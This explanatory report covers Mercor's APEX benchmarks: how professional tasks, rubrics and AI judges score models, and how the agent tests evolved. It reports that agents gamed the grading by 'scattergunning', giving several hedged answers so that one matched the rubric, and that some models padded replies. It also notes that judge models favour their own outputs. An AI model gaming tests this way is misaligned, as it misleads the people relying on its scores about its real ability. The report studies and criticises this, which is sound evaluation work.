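# Mercor's AI Productivity Index and evaluations built by firms that sell training data

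## What is Mercor, and why does a seller of training data publish tests of AI?

The AI Productivity Index, or APEX, is a family of tests that score AI models on work from law, medicine, investment banking and management consulting. Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, published the first version on October 1, 2025, and has since added tests of accounting, software engineering and work by AI agents. Mercor makes its money by selling training material and evaluations, made by professionals, to the companies whose models APEX ranks.

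### What a training-data firm sells

Developers build a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in two broad stages. First they train it to predict vast amounts of text. Then, in post-training, they adapt it to particular kinds of work using worked examples, answers that people have ranked or corrected, and tasks with a scoring rule on which the model can practice. Training-data firms (an older name is data-labeling firms) recruit people to write and grade this material. The firms then check the work and sell it to developers.

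Before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, the makers of AI tests often hired people for this work through crowdwork sites that paid a few dollars an hour. By 2023 doctoral students were writing difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Once a model can produce a passable legal memo, a layperson can no longer spot the memo's errors, so the developer has to pay a lawyer to find them. In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reportedly laid off 500 generalist data workers while it expanded its team of specialists.

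Mercor still offers lower-paid work. Angelo (2026), in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills,’* found Mercor job postings offering from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 an hour for finance experts. One contractor with a background in news and marketing transcribed what happens in videos and rated the quality of generated ones.

The specialists typically produce a task with its source documents and a rubric, which is a list of pass-or-fail statements used to grade an answer. A developer can use such a task to train a model or to test one. Brendan Foody, Mercor's co-founder and chief executive, has said that evaluation and training use the same type of data. A firm that sells training tasks therefore already has the writers, reviewers and format it needs to publish a test.

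### From recruiting to expert data

Mercor began as a recruiter. Foody and two friends from his high-school debate team, Adarsh Hiremath and Surya Midha, came up with the idea at a hackathon in São Paulo, according to Roytburg (2025), in *Meet the world’s youngest self-made billionaire, who skipped finals*. They would match companies with engineers abroad, handle the logistics and keep a cut. Their first client paid $500 a week for a developer, and about 70 percent of that went to the engineer. In 2024, when Mercor raised $30 million at a valuation of $250 million, Reuters' *AI hiring platform Mercor backed by Dorsey, Peter Thiel* still described a hiring business. An expert-data business also spends most of its effort finding, interviewing and paying skilled people remotely, and Mercor moved into that business without changing much of how it operated. An AI still interviews applicants, and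 Mercor staff then review the interviews.

Mercor probably benefited from a rival's trouble. In June 2025 Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI, then a leading training-data firm, for $14.3 billion and hired its founder. Some of Scale's customers reportedly stopped working with it after that. SiliconANGLE (2025) suggested that part of their business went to Mercor, whose annualized revenue rose from $100 million in March 2025 to over $450 million in September.

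Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among Mercor's customers. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, which draws on financial documents and on what Mercor told potential investors, names the same three at the top and adds two newer labs, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. Meta was also a customer until it paused its work with Mercor over a security breach in the spring of 2026, and it had not resumed by July.

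According to those documents, Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than in all of 2025. About 91 percent of it, or some $560 million, came from the industry whose products APEX ranks, the makers of foundation models, which are large general-purpose models on which other products run. Mercor forecasts that foundation-model makers will supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which retells a report by The Information. That projection comes from fundraising material and warrants the usual caution.

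The revenue figures also overstate what Mercor keeps, because they count everything customers pay, including the money it passes on to its experts. 茄子 put the experts' share at about two-thirds, and the gross margin at roughly 27 percent in 2025 and 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

On November 10, 2026, Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its valuation thirteen months earlier. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, noted that the round included a purchase of employees' shares and that Mercor has not said how much of the money is fresh capital. He also cited a July post in which Foody said annualized revenue was above $2 billion as of June. Nvidia, the chip designer, invested in the round and is also a customer. Mercor helps it develop its open models, according to The Information's *Nvidia Discusses Funding Its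 AI Data Supplier Mercor*. One of Nvidia's models ranked 22nd of 23 on the first APEX leaderboard.

The number of people doing the work is harder to determine. The funding announcement, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), mentions more than five million experts "getting paid to train frontier AI models". Mercor reported in July that it pays its network $4 million a day, or about 80 cents a day for each of the five million, so that number presumably includes everyone who has signed up. A company spokesperson gave Angelo a more informative figure of 30,000 contractors hired in 2025. The daily payments are consistent with the revenue figures, because $4 million a day is about $1.5 billion a year, not far from two-thirds of $2 billion.

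### How APEX began

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Mercor argued that a new one was needed because existing benchmarks measured the wrong things. *Introducing APEX* (Foody, Nitski and Vidgen, 2025) called the gap between AI evaluations and what professionals do the biggest obstacle to AI's economic promise. The accompanying paper, *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (Fennelly, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025), made the complaint more specific. MMLU, a widely used benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. GPQA has 448 graduate-level science questions, also multiple choice, on which experts with doctorates score only about 65 percent. A good score on either is weak evidence that a model could draft the memo a partner asked for. The paper makes an exception for programming, where realistic tests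 arrived earlier. A program can be run to see whether it works, but a merger valuation can't be checked that way.

The complaint is fair about the tests' content, but it is less clear that the older tests ranked the models wrongly. Fennelly and colleagues compared APEX scores with published scores on four academic benchmarks and found an average correlation of 0.79, about as high as the academic benchmarks' correlations with one another. The figure is rough because scores were missing for many of the models. Still, anyone who only wanted to know which models were stronger could have learned much of that from the exam-style tests.

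Mercor says it spent more than $500,000 making the 200 tasks of the first version, or more than $2,500 a task. The money paid for the time of professionals, whom Mercor recruited through its own platform. It interviewed candidates for 30 to 45 minutes and paid the promising ones to take a trial of an hour or two in writing prompts and rubrics. The 76 people who contributed had 7.25 years of experience on average, at employers such as Goldman Sachs, McKinsey, the law firm Latham & Watkins and Mount Sinai hospital. They started 300 tasks, and reviewers accepted 200, fifty for each of the four jobs. The contributors estimated that a task would take an expert between one and eight hours. Mercor's website advertised an average rate of $81 an hour at the time, and over $200 for "Senior Domain Experts" with at least four years in their profession. The average rose to $86 by January 2026 and, according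 to Mercor, to more than $95 by July.

OpenAI had published a similar benchmark, GDPval, six days earlier, on September 25. It covers professional tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. As with APEX, people from the occupations wrote the tasks, which included designing a sales brochure and assessing images of a skin lesion. OpenAI released 220 of them publicly. The two tests differ most in how they are scored. In GDPval, experts compare a model's work with a human professional's and judge which is better, whereas APEX scores an answer against a rubric. On the 220 public tasks, the experts rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1 from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, as good as or better than the human's 47.6 percent of the time. GDPval also covers many more occupations than APEX, but its public set has five tasks for each, compared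 with APEX's fifty.

### The outside advisers

Mercor involved well-known people in its benchmark, but accounts differ on who they were and what they did. The paper lists three outsiders as authors: Dominic Barton, a former head of McKinsey; Cass Sunstein, a professor at Harvard Law School; and Eric Topol, a cardiologist at the Scripps Research Institute. Some coverage of the launch also named a former dean of Harvard Business School as a co-author, and Roytburg included Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, in Mercor's "advisory group".

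Neither Summers nor the former dean, Nitin Nohria, is an author of the paper. Fennelly and colleagues thank them among 17 people for feedback and help with the design, implementation and analysis.

It is less clear what the three authors contributed. Roytburg wrote that each adviser, including Summers, helped design the rubrics and the structure of the cases. At the launch, Mercor said only that the advisers had advised on the design and scope of the tasks in their fields. The company's current leaderboard page, *The AI Productivity Index*, credits Sunstein with advice on law, Barton on consulting and Topol on medicine, and names nobody for investment banking. In the paper, the hired professionals write the prompts and rubrics and review one another's work, and the advisers have no separate part in the process, so the smaller role Mercor described seems likelier.

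The main text of the paper does not state whether Mercor paid the advisers or gave them shares. Reuters reported that Summers, whom the paper thanks, invested in Mercor's 2024 funding round, as did Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora. Both men sat on OpenAI's board at the time. The acknowledgments do not mention Summers's investment. This does not show that he influenced any result, but a medical journal would have expected the paper to disclose the investment.

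### Other firms that do both

Mercor's competitors in the training-data business commonly publish tests too. Scale AI has run the SEAL leaderboards since 2024, ranking models on questions that it keeps private so that developers cannot train on them. In 2025, with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, it also published Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, mostly academic. The exam's stated purpose was to distinguish between the best models, which older exams could no longer do because models had come close to full marks on them. Mercor's paper criticizes academic tests, including Scale AI's exam, for lacking a focus on economically valuable work.

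Like Mercor, Surge AI, a third seller of training data, has published a test of professional work. *DAYJOB* (2026) tests AI models on tax work in 50 simulated environments, which together hold 1,789 files, including returns, ledgers, contracts and a photograph of a handwritten receipt. Tax professionals wrote the assignments. In one, a client who has moved out of her condo asks which of two dates would be better for selling it. Both qualify for a tax exemption, but a good adviser would add that she loses it if the sale slips past August 2027. Surge AI says it wants to measure this sort of initiative and judgment, as well as tax knowledge and correct sums. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8 percent of the time, where a pass means meeting at least 95 percent of the criteria.

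These firms say they publish tests because the old ones are too easy or too far from real work. The tests also have a commercial side, and Mercor is fairly open about it. Fennelly and colleagues write that APEX is meant to set a goal for AI progress. A developer that adopts the goal will want training tasks of the same kind, which Mercor offers to license on the leaderboard page. Foody describes a "playbook" in which companies that want their own models first build public evaluations, then post-train a model to cut costs, then train models for their customers. Mercor sells the data and evaluations for this. Hiremath, now co-chief executive, has been telling prospective customers that a model can do well on a public benchmark and still fail on the systems and policies of a particular business. Riley reports that Mercor builds a custom benchmark for each enterprise customer, and that post-training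 starts from there.

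## How does APEX grade professional work, and what do its scores mean?

APEX gives a model a written assignment and the documents needed to complete it, and the model replies once, in text. A second AI model checks the reply against a rubric that a professional wrote for that assignment. Mercor has published two versions of the test, APEX-v1.0 in October 2025 and APEX-v1-extended in December 2025. Its current leaderboard lists the test as APEX-1.

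### From assignment to score

Professionals vetted by Mercor wrote assignments, or prompts, based on their own daily work. For each prompt they looked for freely usable source documents, excluding anything behind a paywall, and made their own where none existed. Reviewers read the prompt first and could drop it or ask for changes. Once they approved it, the professional who wrote it also wrote the rubric, which reviewers then checked. The 200 finished tasks had about six source documents and 29 pass-or-fail criteria each. Mercor (2025) gives an average working time of 3.5 hours per task, based on the experts' estimates rather than measured times.

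The score for a reply is simple:

score = criteria passed ÷ criteria in the rubric

A model's benchmark score is the average of its scores on all tasks. In the first version, Mercor ran each model three times on every task and used the median score.

All criteria in a rubric count equally, whether or not they matter to the client. In a sample legal task that Mercor published, a widower asks whether he owns the recordings of his late wife's three albums and, if not, whether he can get them back from Warner Music. The rubric has 22 criteria. A reply meets one by being laid out as a legal memorandum and another by concluding that he doesn't currently own the copyrights.

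The same rubric also contains what looks like a mistake. Under its criteria, the widower can end Warner's rights only within a window that closes on December 31, 2028, and must give notice at least two years before the rights end. So he has to give notice by the end of 2026. But another criterion rewards advice to do so "before the end of 2028", which could be two years too late. A model that gave the right deadline might lose a point for it. This is one sample, outside the scored set, but the same group of experts wrote it under the same instructions.

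### A buyout, marked out of ten

A finance task from the December paper shows what a percentage score can leave out. In the task, TPG, a private equity firm, is considering buying a European wholesaler of heating and air-conditioning supplies. The model receives a spreadsheet of the company's projections and must raise payroll growth from 5 to 7 percent a year. It must then compare two plans: selling the company in fiscal 2028 for 15 times its annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, or selling it a year later for 16 times. Mercor's rubric covers five numbers for each plan.

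| | Sale in 2028 | Sale in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' annual return | 29.79% | 27.36% |
| Investors' proceeds as a multiple of what they put in | 2.84 | 3.35 |
| Fund manager's share of the profit ("carry") | $16.7 million | $21.2 million |
| Share of the gain due to higher earnings | 17.64% | 18.54% |
| Share of the gain due to a higher price per dollar of earnings | 73.88% | 70.81% |

The prompt sets out how to divide the proceeds. The rubric's answers imply that the investors put in about $45 million and that the 2028 sale leaves about $149 million for the owners. The investors first take back their money plus 8 percent a year for four years, $61.4 million in all. Of the remaining $87.7 million, the company's managers get 5 percent, or $4.4 million. The fund manager gets 20 percent of what is then left, or $16.7 million. The investors get the rest, which brings their total to $128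 million, or 2.84 times what they invested. The rubric accepts answers within about 1 percent of each figure.

Suppose a model gets everything right except the three payout figures for 2029, where it reports an annual return of 31 percent, and so scores 70 percent. Under the correct figures, waiting a year brings in more money but a lower annual return, so the client has to choose between the two. The model's answer makes waiting look better on both counts. Nothing in the reply shows which three numbers are wrong, so the client would have to redo the calculation to find them, and the reply would have saved little work.

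The number of points a model loses also has little to do with the size of its error. A model that calculates the fund manager's 20 percent from the whole profit, instead of the profit above the 8 percent return, misses six of the ten criteria. One that leaves out the payroll change could miss them all. Errors in a legal memo can be easier to fix, because a partner can add a missing citation in minutes. Mercor concedes that scores do not necessarily reflect value and that a reply scoring 60 percent "might be effectively useless".

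GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, had the top score on the first version, averaging 64.2 percent, but it earned full marks on only two of the 200 tasks. According to Mercor, both mainly required simple calculations and looking things up. Full marks were hard to get because there were so many criteria. A model with an independent 95 percent chance of passing each of 29 criteria would pass all of them less than a quarter of the time.

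### The AI judges

Paying professionals to mark every reply would be slow and expensive, so Mercor uses language models, known as LM judges, to do the marking. The first version used three: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each judge received the reply and one criterion, then output a verdict on whether the reply fully met the criterion, with a reason of two or three sentences. The majority verdict determined the result for that criterion.

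Mercor compared the panel's verdicts with human grades on one model's replies and found that they agreed 89 percent of the time. That is a good result, since two graders marking at random would agree about half the time if about half the criteria pass. But the panel and the human graders still disagreed on about one verdict in nine. Such errors matter less for an average, where they can cancel out, than for a claim that a model completed a task in full. Mercor also checked how leniently each judge graded its own replies and those of other models, and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most lenient of the three.

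An agreement figure for one set of judges is weak evidence about another set. RAND, a nonprofit research organization, tested several automated rubric graders and found average errors ranging from 9 to 25 percentage points. The best grader did as well as a small pilot group of non-expert humans, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

### The December 2025 revision

Two months after the launch, Mercor doubled the number of tasks to 400, a hundred for each job, and the number of contributors grew from 76 to 137. It also cut the average rubric from 29 criteria to about 15, partly by removing surplus criteria from the old tasks. The experts' estimates of the time needed for a task fell to an average of 2.7 hours, ranging from half an hour to 20 hours.

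Mercor increased the number of times it ran each model on a task from three to eight and took the mean score. A model's score on a given task typically varied by about 9 points from one run to the next, so chance could considerably affect an average of only three runs. Foody, Nitski and Vidgen (2025), in *Expanding the AI Productivity Index (APEX)*, also announced margins of error for the scores. Those margins cover chance variation, but a flawed rubric or a biased judge could shift a score by more than the margin.

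The change of judge is harder to defend. Mercor replaced the panel with a single model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also one of the ten models on the new leaderboard. Mercor wrote that using a single judge was faster and more transparent and "maintains high quality", but did not report how often the new judge agreed with human graders.

Language models tend to favor their own work when they grade, even when the rubric breaks quality down into pass-or-fail statements. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured this bias on tests where a program can verify whether a reply meets each criterion. When a reply failed a criterion, some judges were over 50 percent more likely to mark it as passed if they had written the reply. On HealthBench, a medical test with more subjective rubrics, the bias moved scores by up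 to 10 points. Using several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it, so Mercor gave up a partial safeguard when it dropped its panel of judges.

Six models appear on both leaderboards, so the published scores allow a rough check for favoritism. The table gives their averages across the four jobs.

| Model | October 2025 (panel) | December 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
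| GPT-5 | 64.2% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 61.3% | 63.5% | +2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 57.3% | −3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.2% | 59.4% | −0.8 |
| o3 | 59.9% | 63.5% | +3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 55.3% | 51.4% | −3.9 |

Both Gemini models' scores fell, and the judge's own score fell by more than any other model's except Claude Opus 4.1's. A judge with a strong bias toward itself should have raised the Gemini scores, so this is decent evidence against a large bias. It doesn't rule out a small one, because Mercor changed the tasks, the rubrics and the judge at the same time, and the old panel also included a Gemini model.

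The question has come up again because Gemini models now lead the ranking. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* does not name the current judge for APEX-1, although it names Gemini models as the judges for several other tests. Results on those tests, and on some with other graders, suggest the lead is mostly real. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists three Gemini 4 models in second to fourth place on a test of banking customer service graded mostly by a program. Two of them lead Mercor's test of AI agents, which a DeepSeek model judges. When Mercor runs OpenAI's GDPval with a Gemini judge, Claude Opus 5.5 comes first with 88.3 percent, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with 85.9. Gemini's margin on APEX-1 may still be a few points too wide. Mercor could settle the question by regrading the same replies with judges from other companies.

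### What the rubrics miss

The first version of APEX has no criteria that subtract points, so a reply that satisfies the rubric keeps its score even if it also cites an invented court case. The judge is unlikely to detect the invention, because it is given one criterion at a time and has no source documents to check the rest of the reply against. Mercor acknowledges this gap, and says its staff read replies and found no systematic pattern of false claims in those with high scores.

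Mercor also worried about scattergunning, which in the first version meant very long replies that happened to contain enough correct statements to pass. It saw some of this in Qwen 3 235B and DeepSeek R1, which gave repetitive and partly off-topic replies on several tasks and still had high average scores. Overall, Mercor's regression of scores on reply length found that length accounted for 2 percent of the variation in scores (R² = 0.02).

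That result makes it unlikely that the first leaderboard was mainly a ranking by length, but it doesn't rule out that padding raises scores. Hard tasks may draw both longer replies and lower scores, which would hide any advantage a longer reply has on the same task. Comparing long and short replies to the same prompt would have been more convincing. The regression also describes models from 2025, before developers had much reason to train for this kind of test. In July 2026 Mercor found that models were raising their scores on its agent test by giving several answers at once (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*).

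APEX is also easier than the jobs it covers, because the model receives every document it needs. Mercor expects scores would be lower if models had to find the information themselves. The prompts also make the tasks easier by spelling out assumptions so that only one answer is right, and the buyout prompt gives the order in which to divide the money. Matt Seck, a former banking analyst whom Mercor hired to write similar tasks, said drafting such a prompt would be more tedious than doing the job yourself.

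The tasks also cover less of the work than the job titles suggest. In the first version, the legal tasks included little or no contract markup, and the banking tasks included little debt financing. Mercor calls the medical job "primary care physician", but the doctors mostly wrote about emergency-department cases. Authors and reviewers also disagreed more about what a good answer was in medicine than in any other field, so the medical rubrics are probably the least certain.

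### From 67 to 81 percent

GPT-5 stayed first in December 2025 with 67.0 percent, followed by Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 64.3. By November 2026, Mercor listed Gemini 4 Argon at 81.1 percent and Gemini 4 Carbon at 80.0, each with a margin of error of about 2 points. The best model from a company other than Google, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 75.6.

The gains differ greatly between jobs. The table compares each job's top score in December 2025 with its top score on Mercor's late-2026 leaderboard, which also includes the newer Gemini 4 Neon.

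| Job | December 2025 | Late 2026 | Current leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management consulting | 64.0% | 87.0% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Investment banking | 63.0% | 83.6% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Law | 77.9% | 79.7% | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Medicine | 65.5% | 76.8% | Gemini 4 Neon |

Law went from the easiest of the four fields to the third easiest, and its top score rose by less than 2 points in a year when AI improved quickly at almost everything else. Models probably didn't stop getting better at legal analysis. Some of the legal criteria may be wrong or debatable, like the one about the widower's deadline, so that no model can meet them reliably. A change in grading could also have affected the scores. Mercor's leaderboard page still lists eight runs per task, while its methodology page lists four. Without the name of the judge, outsiders can't tell whether the two years' scores are on exactly the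 same scale.

Outsiders can run the grading software on 100 tasks that Mercor released in December 2025, but these are an imperfect substitute for the 400 private ones. Mercor called the public set "slightly more challenging", and the ten models scored an average of 6 points lower on it. The difference ranged from almost 12 points lower for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 1 point higher for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer can't work out its place on the leaderboard from a score on the public tasks.

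### Compared with whom?

Mercor presented the first results as evidence of a large gap between AI and human experts. The paper describes models as "far from expert performance" in medicine, and Foody and colleagues wrote in the announcement that even the best models fall short of "the production bar". Neither claim is based on a measured human score. The paper's main text gives no result for professionals doing the tasks under the same conditions, and the announcement does not define that bar.

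The comparison seems to assume that an expert would score 100 percent. A rubric's author might, but another lawyer or doctor working alone for three hours would probably omit some of the listed points or disagree with them. The best models are still behind professionals if professionals average 90 percent, but ahead of them on these tasks if the average is 75. GDPval avoids this problem by comparing models' work directly with human work.

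Mercor could have measured the human score by paying a second professional to do each of the first 200 tasks. At 3.5 hours a task and its advertised average rate of $81 an hour, this would have cost about $57,000, roughly a ninth of what Mercor says it spent making the tasks.

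## What changed when the tests moved from written answers to agents?

In January 2026 Mercor published APEX-Agents, a test in which the model has to find the documents it needs and can take many steps before it replies. An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. It chooses an action, such as opening a file or running code, receives the result, and chooses again until it answers. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes 480 tasks, split evenly between investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, with medicine left out.

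### A simulated workplace

The tasks take place in 33 simulated workplaces, which Mercor calls worlds. In one, consultants help a wellness company expand abroad. To build each world, Mercor gave professionals roles such as partner or analyst and had them work on an invented project for five to ten days, with one of them playing the client. The team's emails, spreadsheets and slides became the world's contents. A world has 166 files on average, many of them irrelevant to any given task.

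The agent can use nine applications, including mail, chat, spreadsheets and a tool for running code. It can't search the web or ask for clarification, and it fails if it takes more than 250 steps. In one short task, it has to calculate the price-to-earnings ratio of Kenvue, a consumer health company, from the share price in a valuation model and the earnings per share in a set of accounts from a specified date. This takes one division, so most of the work is finding the right numbers.

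Rubrics for these tasks have about four criteria each, all essential to the answer, so Mercor gives no partial credit. A reply that meets three out of four criteria scores zero. The main measure, Pass@1, is the share of tasks a model completes in full on a single attempt. All-or-nothing scoring is closer to how a client would judge the work than APEX-1's partial credit.

In January, Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the top score, 24.0 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 23.0 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. Gemini 3 Flash met no criteria in 40 percent of its runs. Mercor (2026) blamed many of the failures on ambiguity, missed files and lost context, and concluded that no model was ready to replace a professional.

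Gemini 3 Flash also graded the replies, including its own. Mercor compared its grades with experts' on 747 criteria and found 11 disagreements. In only one of these did the model wrongly pass its own reply, so favoritism probably didn't decide the ranking, although the sample of its own replies was small.

Mercor also had experts attempt 96 tasks they had not written or reviewed. They took 1.37 hours on average, less than the estimated 1.70, and the exercise revealed minor problems in about a tenth of the tasks. Vidgen and colleagues don't report how many tasks these experts passed, so the January scores also had no human score for comparison.

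### One task, from prompt to grade

The best published record of an agent at work comes from APEX-Accounting, a similar test that Mercor built with Ramp, which sells finance software. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) follows one run set at a law firm that is closing its books for December 2024.

Law firms often pay costs on a client's behalf and expect the money back. A firm can record hard costs, which are payments to outsiders for a particular case, as advances that the client will repay. Soft costs, such as photocopying, count as the firm's own expenses. The agent had to check that the firm's record of advances matched its general ledger and that each cost was classified correctly. The prompt didn't list the files to use.

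The agent, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, used tools 41 times over 19 turns. It listed the files, read five sheets of the advances workbook, opened the trial balance and a settlement summary, and wrote a short program to search the ledger for misplaced costs. It then reported that the two balances matched at zero and that the firm only needed to relabel three payments totaling $2,950.

The agent missed the error that the task's writers had planted. The firm had booked $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees as an expense when it should have recorded them as advances. The agent retrieved the relevant bills but never opened the addendum that authorized the firm to recover the fees, and it concluded from the matching zeros that nothing was wrong.

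The judge then checked the final message against 24 criteria, one at a time, without seeing the steps that led to it. The message met 11 of them, or 45.8 percent.

### Why giving two answers paid off

In early July 2026, Mercor found that agents were scattergunning on APEX-Agents. Bennett and colleagues define this as giving multiple answers when the files support only one, which is hedging rather than padding. As in the first APEX, the rubrics took no points off for wrong statements, so giving a wrong answer alongside the right one did not lower the score.

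Suppose a company's valuation depends on whether the analyst uses the mean or the median of a group of similar companies, and the rubric accepts only the figure based on the median. A model that picks one at random passes half the time, and a model that reports both always passes. All-or-nothing scoring increases the advantage of hedging. If a task has three such choices, a model that guesses passes one time in eight, while one that reports both answers for each choice still always passes.

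Not all of this was gaming, because some of the original tasks left the choice open. Bennett and colleagues concede that giving both figures was arguably correct on those tasks, but they argue that a banker would normally pick one. A banker who wasn't sure could also ask a colleague, which the agent can't do, so a fair test has to put the answer somewhere in the files.

Mercor removed or withheld the scores of models that hedged in this way, and on September 8 it released version 1.1. Professionals audited the tasks three times, and Mercor kept 80 for each job, or 240 in all. Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1* lists 31 worlds and 955 criteria. Where a task had been ambiguous, Mercor added the missing information to its world, for example in an email stating which convention to follow. In the instructions to the model, Mercor now defines scattergunning, warns that hedged answers will get zero, and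 mentions that the files and messages may contain useful context.

The new judge is DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model from a Chinese company. Mercor's staff labeled 1,407 verdicts by hand, refined the judge's instructions with an automated method, and tested the result on 354 of the labeled verdicts that they had set aside. The judge gives zero for a hedged criterion and grades the rest of the reply normally, but under Pass@1 a single zero fails the task.

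The stricter judge also rejects more good work. It marks 8.0 percent of met criteria as failed (its false-negative rate), up from 5.3 percent for the same model without the special instructions. Mercor accepted this because the new judge caught far more hedging and was more accurate overall than the average of three human graders.

If the 8 percent error rate applied evenly, a perfect reply to a task with four criteria would pass only 72 percent of the time (0.92⁴ ≈ 0.72), and no model could score much higher than that on the benchmark. The best models now score above 80, so the errors must cluster in certain replies, probably borderline ones where a remark in parentheses looks like a second answer. The hand-labeled set may well contain more of these than usual.

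Some older models lost more than 20 percent on Pass@1 under the new judge despite the warning, while newer ones generally lost nothing. This suggests that the newest models can commit to an answer when instructed to.

### From 24 to 84 percent

| Date in 2026 | Version | Top model | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Original, 480 tasks | Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% |
| February | Original | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30% |
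| By June | Original | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.6% |
| September 8 | 1.1, 240 tasks | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% |
| November 15 | 1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 84.2% |

The February figure comes from Brand and Burnham's review for the research group Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), and the 49.6 percent comes from Mercor's *Model releases*. On November 15, Mercor also listed Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 80.1 percent. The margins of error are more than 4 points, so the order of the three is uncertain.

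The 60-point rise spans different versions of the test. Between June and September, Mercor halved the number of tasks, rewrote some of them, replaced the judge and installed software packages that agents had often tried to use. Bennett and colleagues write that the clearer tasks raised scores overall.

The switch to version 1.1 probably raised Claude Fable 5.1's score by at least 6 points, even though the model hadn't changed. Just before the switch, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* showed it at 55.7 percent in banking and 65.4 percent in consulting. It was not among the top three in law, where third place was 66.5 percent, so if Mercor had tested it on all three jobs, its average was at most about 62.5 percent. On version 1.1 it scored 68.6 percent.

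The rise since then is easier to interpret because the number of tasks stayed at 240. The top score on version 1.1 went up by almost 16 points in under ten weeks. But Mercor has published those tasks with expert answers, so developers could train on them even though the terms forbid it.

Artificial Analysis, an outside company, has rerun the original version. Its *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark* gives Gemini 3.5 Flash 47.1 percent, close to Mercor's 49.6. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*, the rerun uses Mercor's original data set but Artificial Analysis' own software for running agents, so the similar scores are decent evidence that Mercor ran that model fairly. The rerun's top score in late November was 59.1 percent, for Alibaba's Qwen4 Max. None of Mercor's current leaders appeared in the top three, presumably because Artificial Analysis hadn't run them. The scores above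 80 percent therefore come only from Mercor's own runs. Epoch AI reviewed the benchmark's design but did not report a rerun.

Brand and Burnham suspected that Mercor's software lowered the models' scores. Many of its tools are wrappers around standard Python packages that models already know how to use, and an agent might do better if it could write code instead. Mercor later tried a different setup for accounting, modeled on Ramp's own, and scores rose by only 1.2 points on average. Grok 4.5 gained 7.5 points, the only statistically significant change. But that setup wasn't the code-only one that Brand and Burnham had in mind, so their suspicion could still be right.

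Mercor also tests agents on programming with APEX-SWE, a set of 200 software tasks it made with Cognition, a developer of coding agents. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 67.6 percent.

### Once, or every time?

A model with a Pass@1 of 70 percent might solve the same 70 percent of tasks on every attempt, or it might have a 70 percent chance of solving each task. Someone who uses the model for work would much prefer the first, because they could learn which tasks to trust it with.

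Mercor runs each task several times to distinguish tasks a model solves reliably from those it solves only sometimes. Pass@4 is the share of tasks a model solves at least once in four attempts, and Pass^4 is the share it solves all four times. In January, Mercor used eight attempts per task, and Gemini 3 Flash solved 36.7 percent of tasks at least once and 13.4 percent every time. With the same 24 percent chance on every task, it would have solved about 89 percent at least once and almost none every time. So most tasks were either within its ability or well outside it, and its results varied between attempts on about 23 percent.

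The gap between the two measures is wider in version 1.1. GPT-6 Astra had the highest Pass^4 in September, 56.3 percent, although Claude Fable 5.1 led on single attempts. Bennett and colleagues found that a model would sometimes search the messages and find the convention it needed in one run, but not search them in another. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched them in 93 percent of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about 15 percent.

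Accounting agents were much less reliable. In July 2026 the best model on APEX-Accounting, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4 percent of the criteria, but no model solved more than 2.6 percent of the 160 tasks in every one of eight attempts. On 93 of the tasks, no model ever succeeded. Mercor chose worlds on which three leading models scored badly, so the low scores are partly by design.

The leading models mostly made errors of judgment. Benchek and colleagues classified 74 failures by the top three models and found that none happened because a model misused a tool. In one failure, Claude Fable 5 treated a program director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 of restricted funds.

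### Twelve accountants

On October 1, 2026, Mercor published the kind of human comparison that its earlier tests had lacked. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports that Mercor hired 12 accountants to do four simplified APEX-Accounting tasks without AI, and that they met about 37 percent of the criteria on average. Claude Opus 5 scored 100 percent on all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took between half an hour and three hours.

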